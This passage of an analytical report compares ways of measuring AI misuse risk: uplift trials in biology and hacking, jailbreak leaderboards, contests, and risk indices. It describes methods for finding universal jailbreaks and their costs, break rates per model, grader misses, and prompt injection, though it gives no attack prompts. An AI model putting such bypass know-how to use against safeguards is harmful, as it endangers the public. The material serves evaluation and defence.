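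With AI, novices' accuracy rose from about 5% to just over 17%, or to roughly 3.5 times as high. Zhang and colleagues report that novices with AI were 4.16 times as accurate, but their 95% interval of 2.63 to 6.87 is for an odds ratio. An odds ratio compares the odds of success, which are the chance of succeeding divided by the chance of failing.

The table compares some of their results with those from the laboratory. The laboratory figures are shares of people who succeeded, and the computer figures are average scores.

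| Task | Without AI | With AI | Ratio | Difference, in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Laboratory: three core tasks | 6.6% | 5.2% | 0.79 | −1.4 |
| Laboratory: growing cells | 55.3% | 68.8% | 1.25 | +13.5 |
| Computer: virology questions | 5.1% | 27.7% | 5.4 | +22.6 |
| Computer: human pathogen questions | 10.4% | 41.3% | 4.0 | +30.9 |
| Computer: DNA design | 16.7% | 77.8% | 4.7 | +61.1 |
| Computer: long virology problem | 58.2% | 53.4% | 0.92 | −4.8 |

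The virology questions rank first by ratio, while DNA design ranks first by difference. The difference is more useful for estimating harm because multiplying it by the number of people who try gives the number of extra successes. A ratio of 5 adds very few successes if almost nobody could do the task to begin with.

The long virology problem shows how much a trial's result depends on its baseline. Everyone received the research paper that the problem was based on, so the control group already had information that a model might have helped them find.

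Novices with AI also outscored experts who had only internet access on questions about virology (27.7% against 22.2%) and human pathogens (41.3% against 31.0%), but the experts scored higher on molecular biology (32.5% against 25.3%). The experts had only 15 to 30 minutes per question, while the study aimed to give novices ample time, so the comparison may favor the novices.

*Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026), a review of the field, compares the two trials and suggests that uplift may be much greater for digital analysis than for physical laboratory work. That fits the results, but the trials also differed in their participants, tasks and time limits.

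### Attack plans and hacking

Some earlier trials asked people to plan an attack. In a 2024 study by the research organisation RAND, 15 teams planned biological attacks with or without models from the summer of 2023. Experts found no significant difference in how viable the plans were, and Vaccaro and colleagues give the ratio as 0.94. With only four to six teams in each condition, the study could have detected only a very large effect. OpenAI's trial from the same year, with 100 participants, gave a ratio of 1.15, also not significant. Both results are now mainly of historical interest because the models are several generations old.

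In a much larger planning study from Amazon, *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models*, Gupta, Mohanty and colleagues (2026) collected plans for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear scenarios from 527 participants with limited scientific training. Some wrote a plan with the internet alone and revised it on a second day with a model's help. Others wrote a single plan, either with or without the model. Experts graded the plans without knowing which ones the model had influenced.

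Amazon counted uplift as material only if the model improved the same measure both for people starting from scratch and for people revising a plan. Both improvements had to be statistically significant and equal to at least a tenth of the grading scale. Only the radiological plans met this test. The model also helped people revise the operational parts of their chemical plans, but that alone did not meet the test.

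The rule makes false alarms rare but increases the chance of missing a real danger. Amazon also made its significance test stricter because it compared many measures. Vaccaro and colleagues warn that such corrections can hide real risks, and they recommend reporting results both with and without them, which seems better for a safety test.

Nobody carried out the plans, so the grades are experts' guesses about what would have happened. Amazon tested the model before its release and published the study in July 2026, but Gupta and colleagues don't name the model. Outsiders therefore can't tell which generation it belongs to or compare the result with its scores on public tests.

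In cybersecurity, Meta's *CYBERSECEVAL 3* (2024) reports a trial in which volunteers attempted a four-phase hacking challenge. Novices completed 22% more phases with a model than without one (39 versus 32), while experts completed 6% fewer. Neither difference was significant, and no novice finished all four phases within the hour allowed. The same volunteers worked under both conditions, so practice may have affected the results. *Bridging Expertise Gaps* (2025), a study of defensive work, found that people got significantly better at detecting intrusions when they worked with a model.

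Meta's trial is a poor guide to current systems because models can now complete some simulated attacks without human help. A novice using such a model may only need to name a target. The novice's result would then be close to the model's own score, so capability tests should predict uplift better in hacking than in laboratory biology.

### High scores and little help

OpenAI's o3, which had beaten most experts on SecureBio's virology test, was one of the models available in Hong's laboratory. Hindustan Times' *How AI tools could enable bioterrorism* reports the virology scores alongside the trial's result. Together they show that a model can score far above experts without giving novices a large advantage in the laboratory. The trial compared AI with no AI, so it can't show whether the virology test puts models in the wrong order, even though the contrast looks like a failure of convergent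 validity.

The trial may have found no significant difference because it was too small for such difficult tasks. The researchers had expected 18.8% of the control group and 40.4% of the AI group to finish the core tasks. At the control group's actual completion rate, the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of finishing. The lack of a significant result is therefore weak evidence against a moderate benefit.

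The trial by Hong and colleagues is much better evidence against a very large gain than against a smaller one. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that a trial should have at least a 95% chance of detecting the smallest effect that would raise a safety concern, and give a fivefold gain as an example. With the control group's success rate of 6.6%, detecting a fivefold gain would take roughly 55 people per group, fewer than Hong and colleagues had. The confidence interval from Hong and colleagues' trial also excludes a gain that large. But fivefold seems too high a threshold, since doubling the number of novices who could make a virus would already be serious.

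Bad advice from the models also held people back. *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (Rodriguez, Mak and Admans, 2026) reports a reanalysis of the trial by SecureBio and RAND, which looked closely at the DNA task. To succeed, participants had to choose the right pieces of DNA from a list, which they could do entirely at a computer. The original analysis counted 56 people in the AI group as choosing correctly, but many of them had ordered several pieces, and their notebooks showed that they went on to use the wrong ones.

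| What happened to the AI group in the DNA task | People |
|---|---|
| Never requested materials | 17 |
| Used the wrong pieces or the wrong method | 31 |
| Used the right pieces and method, but failed in the laboratory | 17 |
| Succeeded | 12 |

Among the 29 people who made the right choices, 41% succeeded. The original count implied 21%, which made laboratory work look like a much greater obstacle. The 41% may be too high, because people who chose correctly were probably also more careful in the laboratory. Joe Torres, one of the trial's authors, told Hindustan Times that models would often "rapidly produce answers that looked plausible but were wrong". Rodriguez and colleagues report that 2026 models no longer make several of the consequential mistakes, and think future trials could find more uplift.

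Novices may also have benefited less because they used the models poorly. On molecular biology questions in the Scale AI trial, models working alone scored 49.2%, almost twice the score of novices with model help. But on the human pathogen questions, the novices matched the models' average, so the gap varies widely between tests. In the laboratory, 40% of the AI group never uploaded an image for a model to examine. Yet people who used the models more, or uploaded more images, were no more likely to succeed at growing cells.

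The quality of people's questions may matter more than the number they ask. Rodriguez and colleagues found that mid-2025 models handled poorly written questions much worse than 2026 models do. Because a better model can make up for a poorly written question, it is hard to tell whether a poor result comes from a weak model or an unskilled user.

The remaining explanation is that participants lacked hands-on skill. Both groups named YouTube as their most helpful resource, ahead of any single model, which suggests that they needed to see the techniques. A practical obstacle could also explain why 17 people failed despite having the right DNA and method. But novices did well at growing cells, which the researchers had thought would be hard because it depends on manual technique. That was also the task where AI most clearly helped. If hands-on skill were the main barrier, we would expect AI to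 help more with choosing DNA at a computer than with growing cells.

In the DNA task, wrong choices stopped more people than failed lab work did, and bad advice from the models probably explains many of those choices. Across the whole trial, there were so few completions that the size of AI's benefit is uncertain. Neither finding gives much reason to expect the same result from a repeat with current models.

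In Amazon's study, experts rated the model's instruction as equal to an expert's or better in 69% of the chemical plans they assessed and 68% of the radiological ones, but only the radiological plans showed material uplift. Answers of similar quality can therefore help people more in one field than in another.

### How large a trial would have to be to rank models

Most trials compare AI with no AI because developers want to know whether a model crosses a threshold. In both biology trials, participants could switch between models from several companies. This is realistic, but the results can't be attributed to any one model. In the laboratory trial, OpenAI's models produced about 42% of the text, Google's 33% and Anthropic's 26%, and GPT-5 became available during the trial.

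Such a trial can give a ranking a reference point, but it doesn't rank the systems. It indicates that a group of models including o3 made novices perhaps 1.4 times as likely to succeed at a laboratory task. We can't infer from it how much more a model with a higher virology score would help, or which of two models in the group was more useful.

Anthropic has compared individual models in a trial where people drafted plans for acquiring biological weapons. Vaccaro and colleagues list ratios of 2.5 for Claude Opus 4, 1.7 for Claude Sonnet 4 and 1.5 for Claude Sonnet 3.7. Only the people using Opus 4 did significantly better than those working without AI. Anthropic's earlier report on Sonnet 3.7 gave a ratio of 2.1 for the same kind of task, which would rank that model above Sonnet 4. Ratios from different trials are therefore a poor basis for ranking models, even when the company and the type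 of task are the same. Anthropic did not give the number of participants in either trial, so readers can't judge how reliable the ranking is.

A standard formula gives the approximate number of people needed to separate two models. If a share *p* of people succeed with one model and a share *q* with the other, each model needs about

7.85 × [*p*(1 − *p*) + *q*(1 − *q*)] ÷ (*p* − *q*)²

participants. The constant 7.85 gives the trial an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 0.05 threshold. In the table, the weaker model has the success rate of Hong's AI group, and the rate for the stronger model is hypothetical.

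| Outcome | Weaker model | Stronger model | People needed per model |
|---|---|---|---|
| DNA task | 15.6% | 31.2% | about 110 |
| Growing cells | 68.8% | 78.8% | about 300 |
| Three core tasks | 5.2% | 10.4% | about 410 |
| Three core tasks | 5.2% | 7.8% | about 1,410 |

The gap in the first row is plausible for models a generation apart. If all 60 people who requested materials had used the right DNA and method, and 41% of them had then succeeded, the success rate for the whole AI group would have doubled to about 32%. A trial with about 220 people could detect that increase. Distinguishing two closely matched models on the core tasks, as in the last row, would take about 2,800 people, 18 times as many as Hong and colleagues recruited. Both models would probably be out of date by the time such a trial ended.

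Researchers could recruit fewer participants by counting the steps each person completes, which gives more information than a pass or fail. They could also use computer tasks, where one participant can answer many questions, but these would leave out the laboratory work that makes Hong's trial so informative.

Vaccaro and colleagues propose predicting uplift from test scores instead. Researchers would run trials on several models, work out how closely scores on each test track the measured uplift, and use the resulting formula to estimate uplift for new models. They would run a full trial only as an occasional check or when the estimate was worryingly high. Deriving the formula would require results for many models on the same task, but existing trials differ too much in their tasks, participants and grading to provide them.

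## Red-team tests of safeguards

A malicious user can benefit from a model's abilities only if its safeguards don't block the answers. Evaluators often turn safeguards off for capability tests and uplift trials, so those results can't show how well a system resists misuse. Red-teamers test this directly by trying to get the system to help with harmful tasks, and evaluators can use their results to rank systems by how hard the safeguards are to bypass.

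### How attacks become a ranking

Testers should give every system in a red-team ranking the same harmful requests. Otherwise a model could look secure only because they asked it for things that any model would refuse.

Testers should also put equal effort into attacking each system. Equal effort could mean the same attacks, the same number of attempts or the same hours of expert time, and the choice can change the results a great deal. Cisco, which sells security products, attacked 15 models with single messages and with longer conversations. Single messages got past Claude Opus 4.5's safeguards 2.19% of the time and GPT-5.4's 2.74% of the time. In conversations, the rate rose to 11.16% for Opus 4.5 and to more than twice that, 24.68%, for GPT-5.4. The rates for Gemini 3 Pro and Grok 4.1 Fast rose by more than 54 percentage points, while three Amazon models were harder to break in conversations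 than with single messages.

A grader then decides whether each answer gave real help. Testers can collect hundreds of thousands of answers, so they usually have a model grade them, and they check a sample by hand. The grader has to count answers that open with a refusal but then help, and exclude those that sound willing but contain nothing useful.

The simplest summary of the grades is the break rate, the share of attempts that get past the safeguards. Testers can instead count universal jailbreaks, each of which defeats the safeguards on most harmful requests in a field, or estimate how hard it is to find one. These measures can rank models differently. Suppose testers try 100 attacks on two models. On model X, every attack works on 10% of the requests. On model Y, one attack works on all of them and the other 99 never work. X has a break rate of 10% and Y has a break rate of 1%, but only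 Y has a universal jailbreak. Y is more useful to an attacker with a long project and many questions once he has found that jailbreak.

### FAR.AI's leaderboard

In July 2026, the non-profit research organisation FAR.AI published *AI Security Leaderboard* (Timm, Struppek and colleagues, 2026), a ranking based on universal jailbreaks. The ranking used 360 harmful requests, divided equally among five fields: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear, explosive, and cyber threats. Half were technical requests with little or no innocent use, each reviewed by two outside experts. The other half stated a harmful aim more plainly.

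FAR.AI built its attacks by combining 67 techniques, mostly adapted from public sources. Software assembled 1,000 combinations at random, and an experienced red-teamer chose another 500. FAR.AI tried all 1,500 on each model, testing in stages to save money. An attack first had to work on at least four of eight requests in a field, and then on at least half of 24 new ones. FAR.AI tried the attacks that passed both stages on all 72 requests in the field and called an attack universal if it worked on at least 75% of them.

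| Model | Universal jailbreaks in 1,000 random attacks | Universal jailbreaks in 500 expert attacks | Average cost of finding one by random search |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | 63 | 385 | about $58 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 18 | 231 | about $278 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0 | 0 | above $14,200 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0 | 0 | above $14,200 |

The models also differed when FAR.AI made each of the 360 requests ten times without an attack. Grok 4.5 gave harmful help at least once on 15 requests, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Sol on one each, and Fable 5 on none.

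Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro have clearly weaker safeguards overall, but all four models tie in biology, where FAR.AI found no universal jailbreaks. However, the launch statement, *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), reports that $58 was enough to develop an attack on Grok 4.5 that worked in every field.

Companies may have stronger safeguards against biological misuse than against other kinds. All four systems blocked at least 80% of the biology requests before the model began to answer, whereas Gemini 3.1 Pro blocked none of the cyber requests at that stage. AISI has seen a similar pattern. In *State of Jailbreaks*, a talk about the institute's red-teaming, Davies (2025) describes one model that his team took about five hours to jailbreak for biological misuse and about ten minutes for other harmful requests.

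Errors by FAR.AI's automated grader could also explain part of the result. Members of FAR.AI's red team labelled 600 answers by hand, and the grader's labels matched theirs on 89%. The grader counted 2.3% of failed attacks as successes, but it missed 23.6% of the real successes, and in biology it missed a third. At that rate, an attack that worked on every biology request would score about 67%, too low to count as universal. In cybersecurity, where the grader missed 11.4%, an equally successful attack would score about 89% and pass easily. The grader probably misses fewer answers when an attack works very well, and ten expert attacks passed in biology on an older model, Grok 4.3. Even so, these errors make the comparison between fields less reliable than the comparison between models.

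Timm and colleagues argue that the successful attacks the grader missed don't affect how the models compare. This seems right for the two weaker models, since the grader missed similar shares of successes on Gemini 3.1 Pro (24.7%) and Grok 4.3 (23.0%). The miss rate can't be measured for the stronger models, Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5, because none of the 100 hand-labelled answers from each counted as a successful attack after a second review.

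### What the dollar figures mean

The costs in the table are averages: FAR.AI divided what it spent attacking a model by the number of universal jailbreaks it found. But an attacker may need only one, and ten near-copies of the same jailbreak don't represent ten separate weaknesses. Timm and colleagues therefore also estimate the expected cost to an attacker who tries attacks in random order, screens each one cheaply and stops at the first that proves reliable:

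cost = *c* × [8 + *s* × (103 − 8)] × (*N* ÷ *W*) × *R*

Here *c* is the average price of one attempt, and *s* is the average chance that an attack passes a screening on 8 requests. Testing an attack that passes takes 103 attempts in all, enough to distinguish a success rate of 75% from one of 85% with reasonable confidence. *N* is the number of attacks in the pool, and *W* is roughly the number of universal jailbreaks among them. *R* corrects for near-copies among the successful attacks. It equals 1 if they are all different and grows as they become more alike.

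Suppose an attempt costs 20 cents, 5% of attacks pass the screening, and 20 in 1,000 are universal. The attacker makes an average of 12.75 attempts per attack and goes through about 50 attacks, which costs about $128. If the 20 universal attacks are so similar that they amount to only ten, *R* is 2 and the cost doubles.

| Estimated cost of one universal jailbreak | Grok 4.5 | Gemini 3.1 Pro |
|---|---|---|
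| Chemical | $102 | $307 |
| Biological | above $14,200 | above $14,200 |
| Radiological and nuclear | $136 | $393 |
| Explosives | $164 | $316 |
| Cyber | $206 | $581 |

Grok 4.5 is cheaper to break than Gemini 3.1 Pro by either method, and this order held under every change FAR.AI made to the formula's settings. The order of fields, however, depends on the method. Cyber was Grok's weakest field by average cost, at $24, but by the formula it was the most expensive of the four fields in which FAR.AI found a universal jailbreak. Many of the cyber jailbreaks may have been near-copies, which would lower the average cost without making the first one easier to find.

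All these figures apply to an attacker who already has FAR.AI's tools. They are useful for comparing models, but a criminal without those tools would face different costs.

Fable 5 and Sol could still have universal jailbreaks, even though the test found none in 1,000 random attacks. If a share *p* of all possible attacks were universal, the chance of missing every one in 1,000 random draws would be (1 − *p*)^1000, which is 5% when *p* is about 0.3%. The test therefore makes a rate above 0.3% unlikely, but it can't exclude a lower one. FAR.AI's techniques can form more than 100 million combinations, so even a rate of 0.3% would mean at least 300,000 universal jailbreaks.

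With no successes, *W* would be zero and the formula would give an infinite cost. FAR.AI instead sets *W* to about 3, because a search that should find three successes on average will still find none about 5% of the time. This gives the lower bound of $14,200. If FAR.AI had tried twice as many attacks and still found nothing, the bound would have roughly doubled without any change in the model, so we shouldn't read it as the price of breaking Fable 5 or Sol, or conclude that the two are equally secure.

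*AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It*, an AI Frontiers article co-written by a FAR.AI researcher, reports a universal jailbreak that got Sol to help with cyberattacks. This doesn't contradict FAR.AI's result, which covers only the attacks FAR.AI tried, but it shows that a zero means little without a description of those attacks.

### How firm the order is

FAR.AI's random and expert searches ranked the weak spots in almost the same order. Timm and colleagues compared the two searches' average success rates for Grok and Gemini in each of the five fields, which gave ten pairs of results. The rank correlation was 0.93, where 1 would mean an identical order and 0 no relationship. A developer could therefore probably use random search to find the fields where its safeguards are weakest, without paying an expert.

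This correlation is only modest evidence of convergent validity. Both searches used the same techniques, requests and grader, so any flaws in these would affect both. One red-teamer designed all the expert attacks. With ten pairs, the 95% interval around the correlation runs from roughly 0.7 to 0.98, even if we treat the pairs as independent. The correlation leaves out Fable 5 and Sol, so it can't help determine which of them is more secure.

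Random search found 3.5 times as many universal jailbreaks on Grok 4.5 as on Gemini 3.1 Pro, while the expert's attacks found 1.7 times as many. The difference in the random search is far too large to be due to chance, so Grok's ranking below Gemini looks reliable for this kind of attack, but the size of the gap depends on the attacker's skill.

A new version of a model can also rank as safer than its predecessor in one field and less safe in another. Expert attacks produced ten universal jailbreaks for biology on Grok 4.3 and none on Grok 4.5. In the other four fields, they produced about as many on Grok 4.5 as on Grok 4.3, or more, and random search found more on Grok 4.5 overall. Grok 4.5 would therefore rank as safer than Grok 4.3 on biological weapons but not on explosives.

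Rankings of safeguards can go out of date quickly. FAR.AI's July results predate GPT-6 Astra and Google's Gemini 4 models, though it plans to add new models to the leaderboard as companies release them. In July, F5 Labs (2026), part of another security company, gave Grok 4.3 a security score of 16.25, the lowest among the latest flagship models, and Claude Sonnet 5 the highest, 93.08. A later edition of F5 Labs' *CASI and ARS Leaderboards* ranks Grok 4.7 third, with 93.31, just above Claude Opus 5. The newer Grok ran in its "High" mode, which may account for some of the gain. Cisco found that the break rate for Grok 4.1 Fast in conversations was almost 45 points lower with its reasoning mode on.

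### Gray Swan's contests

Gray Swan, a company that tests AI security, pays members of the public to break models in contests. It keeps the models anonymous so participants can't concentrate on a company they dislike. Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker* reports on 19 contests since September 2024 and includes results from the company's own benchmarks.

In the November 2026 contest, 4,508 people made 5.7 million attempts, each a single message, and 157,308 attempts (2.8%) succeeded. Among the 24 models that Gray Swan ranked, OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Terra was the hardest to break, with 0.3% of attempts succeeding, and Nvidia's Nemotron 3.5 Super VL was the easiest, with 11.4%.

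An attacker can try more than once, so the success rate per attempt understates the attacker's overall chance of success. If each attempt succeeds independently with probability *p*, the chance of at least one success in *n* attempts is 1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*.

| | One attempt | 20 attempts | 100 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.1 Terra | 0.3% | about 6% | about 26% |
| Contest average | 2.8% | about 43% | about 94% |
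| Nemotron 3.5 Super VL | 11.4% | about 91% | over 99.9% |

As the number of attempts grows, the order stays the same but the gap narrows. Nemotron is 38 times as likely as Terra to break on a single attempt, about 16 times as likely over 20 attempts, and about four times as likely over 100. A low break rate therefore gives much more protection against a casual attacker than against a persistent one.

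However, attempts are unlikely to be independent. Someone whose first message fails will often send a similar one that fails for the same reason, so the formula overstates their chance of success over 20 attempts. It understates the chance for someone who learns from each failure. A person who finds a working attack can also reuse it many times, so a single discovery may amount to hundreds of breaks.

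Participants in the contest probably differed greatly in skill. Only 1,179 of them, about a quarter, broke any model, and they averaged 133 breaks each. If every message had a 2.8% chance of success, whoever sent it, a participant who sent 100 messages would have had a 94% chance of at least one break. The other explanation, that most participants sent very few messages, is less likely.

Differences in attackers' skill could change the 20-attempt figures a lot. Suppose Terra's 0.3% success rate came from one attacker in 100 who succeeds 30% of the time, while the other 99 never do. After 20 attempts each, only about 1% of attackers would have broken it, compared with 6% if every attempt had the same independent chance of success. If one attacker in five could break Nemotron 57% of the time and the rest never could, about 20% would succeed within 20 attempts, rather than 91%. The better measure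 would be the share of people who break each model within a fixed number of attempts.

Success rates from different sources can also cover different numbers of attempts. Help Net Security's *Attackers keep finding new ways to fool AI* (2025) cites an International AI Safety Report figure of about 50% success within ten attempts for prompt injection, in which an attacker slips malicious instructions into what a model reads. If the attempts were independent, that would be about 6.7% per attempt. Prompt injection often targets a model's legitimate user, so the figure is also a poor guide to how much the model would help a malicious user.

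Gray Swan's benchmarks for chemical and biological weapons cover 54 models. Among three of the newest, GPT-6.2 Astra had the lowest break rates per attempt (1.4% for chemical and 2.9% for biological requests), followed by GPT-6.2 Sol (2.3% and 3.3%) and Gemini 4 Neon (5.7% and 6.2%). All three were easier to break in biology than in chemistry, the opposite of what FAR.AI found for Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. The two comparisons used different models, requests and measures, so both could be right, but they don't support a general claim that biology has the stronger safeguards.

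Gray Swan has commercial ties to companies that it ranks. It sells developers tests, which it advertises in *The Evaluation Frontier Labs Trust Before They Ship*. Forbes' *Vojska od 15.000 hakera ovog AI startupa testira Claude, GPT-5 i Gemini* lists OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI among its clients, and reports that Gray Swan raised $40 million from investors. Gray Swan's co-founder Zico Kolter sits on the board of the OpenAI Foundation. iAfrica reports that Gray Swan says it funds its public evaluations itself and controls the findings.

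An OpenAI model came first in the November contest, but there is no evidence that these ties affected the result. Nvidia's model came last, although Nvidia also works with Gray Swan, on new benchmarks. The ties are still a good reason for testers without such clients to repeat the comparison. AISI is a government body, and FAR.AI names no funder for the leaderboard in its acknowledgements.

### Ability, stronger attackers and monitoring

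Bypassing a model's safeguards matters more if the model is capable, and red-team rankings usually don't measure capability. FAR.AI checked that answers were specific and relevant, but not whether they were accurate or would help anyone cause harm. A weak model that gives plausible but wrong answers to every harmful question could rank as the most dangerous system on this kind of leaderboard.

Davies presents evidence that more capable models do not reliably have stronger or weaker safeguards, which suggests that red-team rankings need a separate measure of ability. In a contest that AISI ran with Gray Swan, models that resisted attack better scored only slightly higher on GPQA, a test of graduate-level science questions. Differences in GPQA scores accounted for about 10% of the variation in resistance (R² = 0.097). GPQA is a rough measure of ability, and the contest took place in 2025 or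 earlier, but F5 Labs found a similar mismatch in July 2026. The flagship models' average performance ranged only from about 38% to 53%, while their security scores ranged from 16 to 93.

AISI's team took about ten minutes to break one model's safeguards and more than seven hours to break those of another model released six months later. Davies attributes the improvement mainly to companies' investment in protections such as separate filters and extra training. Equally capable models can therefore differ in how hard they are to break, so evaluators have to measure both capability and the strength of safeguards. Some researchers build indices that combine the two.

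Jailbroken answers may also be worse than the model's normal ones. Timm and colleagues cite earlier research that found this drop in quality, but also a 2026 study in which it disappeared as models became more capable. If the later finding holds, a leading model's score without safeguards is a fair estimate of what an attacker would get after jailbreaking it.

FAR.AI also left out attacks that adapt to the target's responses, because running them for every model and request would have cost too much. Adaptive attacks are especially useful against well-defended models, where fixed attacks tend to fail. Leaving them out probably matters little for Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, which were already easy to break, but it matters much more for Fable 5 and Sol, which are now tied, because an adaptive attack could break only one of them.

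AISI's experience suggests that a determined expert could usually break a model that scores zero on FAR.AI's leaderboard. By December 2025, the institute's team had broken every model it had tried. Davies measures a model's resistance by how long the team takes to break it, and calls this a rough metric. It captures adaptive attacks, but it depends on the team's skill. Since the team is getting better, a newer model that takes as long to break as an older one is probably more secure.

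Monitoring can protect a system even after a jailbreak works, because the company may notice a run of suspicious requests, close the account and fix the weakness. An attacker who followed FAR.AI's procedure on Grok 4.5 would send at least 200 harmful requests on average before confirming a universal jailbreak. If the company closed accounts after 20 such requests, the attacker would need a steady supply of new ones, and the $58 would be a small part of the total cost. The leaderboard ranking does not reflect whether a company checks its logs.

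A ranking of separate systems is a poor measure of total risk if attackers can choose among them, because an attacker whom Fable 5 refuses may turn to a weaker system.

### Proposals for common standards

FAR.AI published a pass mark, the Minimal Standard for Safeguards, alongside its ranking. To pass, a model must not reliably give help with weapons of mass destruction or cyberattacks under any of a defined set of easily available attacks. Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro failed. Other developers already use defences that stop these attacks, so a company has little excuse for failing. A pass means only that the model resisted attacks of this kind, and FAR.AI intends to make the standard harder as attacks improve.

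*Towards a Common Standard for Evaluating Frontier AI Safeguards Against Biological Misuse*, a paper from the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), recommends that companies test safeguards on shared benchmarks and report both how easily attackers can bypass them and how well the model performs after a bypass. Reporting performance would add some of the information about a model's abilities that red-team rankings lack.

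GovAI also wants companies to report how often safeguards block harmless requests. Without this figure, a system that refused every question about biology would get a perfect score. FAR.AI's test used only harmful requests. Fable 5's filters blocked all 360 before the model could answer, which is a good result, but it doesn't show whether a vaccine researcher could use the system.

Under the GovAI proposal, companies would report separately on each major way they offer a model. The proposal also sketches "safeguard levels", which would indicate whether jailbreak results, access controls and monitoring after release are together adequate against a given type of attacker. These levels are closer to what a misuse ranking needs than a break rate is, but someone would have to decide how to weight each part.

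MLCommons, an industry consortium whose members include AI developers, has focused on making attacks comparable. Its test, described in *Announcing a New Standard for AI Security Measurement*, first measures the share of ordinary harmful requests that a system answers safely. It then applies a standard set of attacks and measures the share again with the same grader. MLCommons calls the difference between the two shares the "Resilience Gap". All 39 models it tested did worse under attack.

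The gap between a system's normal score and its score under attack is useful to a developer improving its own system, but ranking systems by that gap can put them in the wrong order. Suppose one system gives safe answers 99% of the time normally and 85% under attack, while another falls from 70% to 62%. The second has the smaller gap, 8 points against 14, yet it gives harmful answers far more often. The score under attack is a better basis for ranking systems by misuse potential. MLCommons' *Jailbreak T2T Benchmark v0.5* withheld the names of the systems, so buyers and regulators couldn't use either measure from its first results.

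In 2026, MLCommons followed this test with a method for classifying attacks, which it says is not a benchmark. The method assigns each attack to exactly one category based on how the attack works, so that two laboratories can check whether they have tested the same range. MLCommons also recommends checking the grader separately on each category, because a grader that is accurate on average can still consistently misjudge one type of attack. FAR.AI published its grader's error rates by field and by model, but a breakdown by type of attack would show whether some successful jailbreaks were systematically missing from its counts.

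Even if evaluators used the same set of attacks, they would need to agree on how serious each successful one is. Anthropic notes that developers and governments have no agreed framework for describing the severity of jailbreaks, and has proposed a scale for it, starting with cybersecurity.

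## Indices and risk models that combine the evidence

Capability tests, trials with people and red-team tests can each rank the same systems differently. Developers and regulators have to decide which system needs attention first, so researchers have looked for ways to combine the results. Some calculate an index from test scores, and some sort systems into categories by expert judgement. Others build a risk model, which estimates how many attacks people would attempt, how many would succeed and how much damage they would do. All of these methods need a rule for weighing ability against safeguards, and the rule can affect the ranking as much as the test results do.

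### Three systems under four rules

In a hypothetical example, system A scores 90 out of 100 for capability, and its safeguards block 80% of harmful requests. System B scores 60 and blocks 60%, and system C scores 30 and blocks 10%. One simple rule multiplies capability by the share of harmful requests that get through. Another averages capability with the weakness of the safeguards, which is 100 minus the percentage they block.

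| Rule | A | B | C | Most to least dangerous |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Capability × unprotected share | 18 | 24 | 27 | C, B, A |
| Average of capability and weakness | 55 | 50 | 60 | C, A, B |
| Capability × unprotected share, if harm requires a capability of at least 50 | 18 | 24 | 0 | B, A, C |
| Capability alone, with safeguards removed | 90 | 60 | 30 | A, B, C |

Each system comes first under at least one rule, although the test results are the same throughout.

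A passes B in the second row because an average lets a high score on one part make up for a low score on the other. Multiplying prevents this, since a zero on either part gives a zero overall. That seems more realistic, because an attacker needs both a capable model and a way past its safeguards. The average also gives an absurd result for a system with no capability and no safeguards, which would score 50, the same as B. No choice of weights would put B first, since A leads if capability gets more than about 54% of the weight and C leads if it gets less.

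C falls to last in the third row because of what we assume about partial help. Plain multiplication implies that a model scoring 30 is a third as useful to an attacker as one scoring 90. But if the attacker needs a working virus, advice that gets him a third of the way may be worth nothing. We can reflect this by setting a minimum score or by squaring capability before multiplying. Squaring gives 1,620 for A, 1,440 for B and 810 for C, which puts A first. We can't tell from the test scores which version is right, because a score of 60 doesn't necessarily mean twice as much help as 30.

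The last row assumes that the safeguards no longer work, as when an attacker steals a model or retrains a downloaded one. A persistent attacker can produce the same ranking without removing the safeguards, if each attempt has an independent chance of getting through and we multiply capability by the chance that at least one attempt succeeds.

| Attempts | A | B | C | Leader |
|---|---|---|---|---|
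| 1 | 18 | 24 | 27 | C |
| 2 | 32 | 38 | 30 | B |
| 4 | 53 | 52 | 30 | A |
| 10 | 80 | 60 | 30 | A |

System C is the most dangerous when attackers give up after one refusal, and system A is the most dangerous when they try four or more times. An index based on the single-attempt break rate therefore ranks systems by the risk from the least determined attackers.

### Scored indices

Concordia AI, an AI safety organisation in China, publishes an index that gives models from 15 developers capability and safety scores, and a Risk Index in each of four fields: cyberattacks, biological risks, chemical risks and loss of control. In its edition for the third quarter of 2025, the highest Risk Index so far had risen over the previous year by 38% in biology, 31% in cyberattacks and 17% in chemistry. These increases show a trend but don't measure how much expected harm has grown.

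OpenAI's GPT models and Anthropic's Claude models had low indices in all four fields. They also resisted jailbreaks well, so they probably resemble system A, which ranks low only if its safeguards count in its favour.

Concordia also identifies a Pareto frontier, which doesn't require choosing weights. A model is on the frontier if no other model is both more capable and less safe. Suppose we add a system D with a capability of 50 and safeguards that block 70% of requests. B is more capable than D and blocks fewer requests, so B is more dangerous under any rule that treats capability and weak safeguards as adding to risk, and D is off the frontier. A, B and C are all on it, because none of them is both more capable and less safe than another. The frontier can show which systems deserve a closer look, but it doesn't rank them. Most models on Concordia's frontier were reasoning models, which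 work through a problem at length before answering. Reasoning models scored much higher than other models on capability but about the same on safety.

When a ranking averages many tests, the choice of tests can also decide which model comes first. *DeepSight* (Zhang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) ranked 14 models by their plain average on nine tests of severe risks, where higher scores mean safer behaviour. Kimi-K2-Thinking came first overall but tied for last on manipulation, where a high score means the model resists attempts to draw it into manipulative behaviour. The last column below gives the average without WMDP, one of the nine tests.

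| Model | Average of nine tests | Manipulation | WMDP | Average without WMDP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi-K2-Thinking | 74.9 | 1.1 | 93.2 | 72.6 |
| GPT-4o | 73.6 | 33.3 | 66.9 | 74.5 |
| GPT-5.2 | 73.1 | 23.3 | 74.4 | 73.0 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 70.9 | 4.4 | 55.8 | 72.7 |
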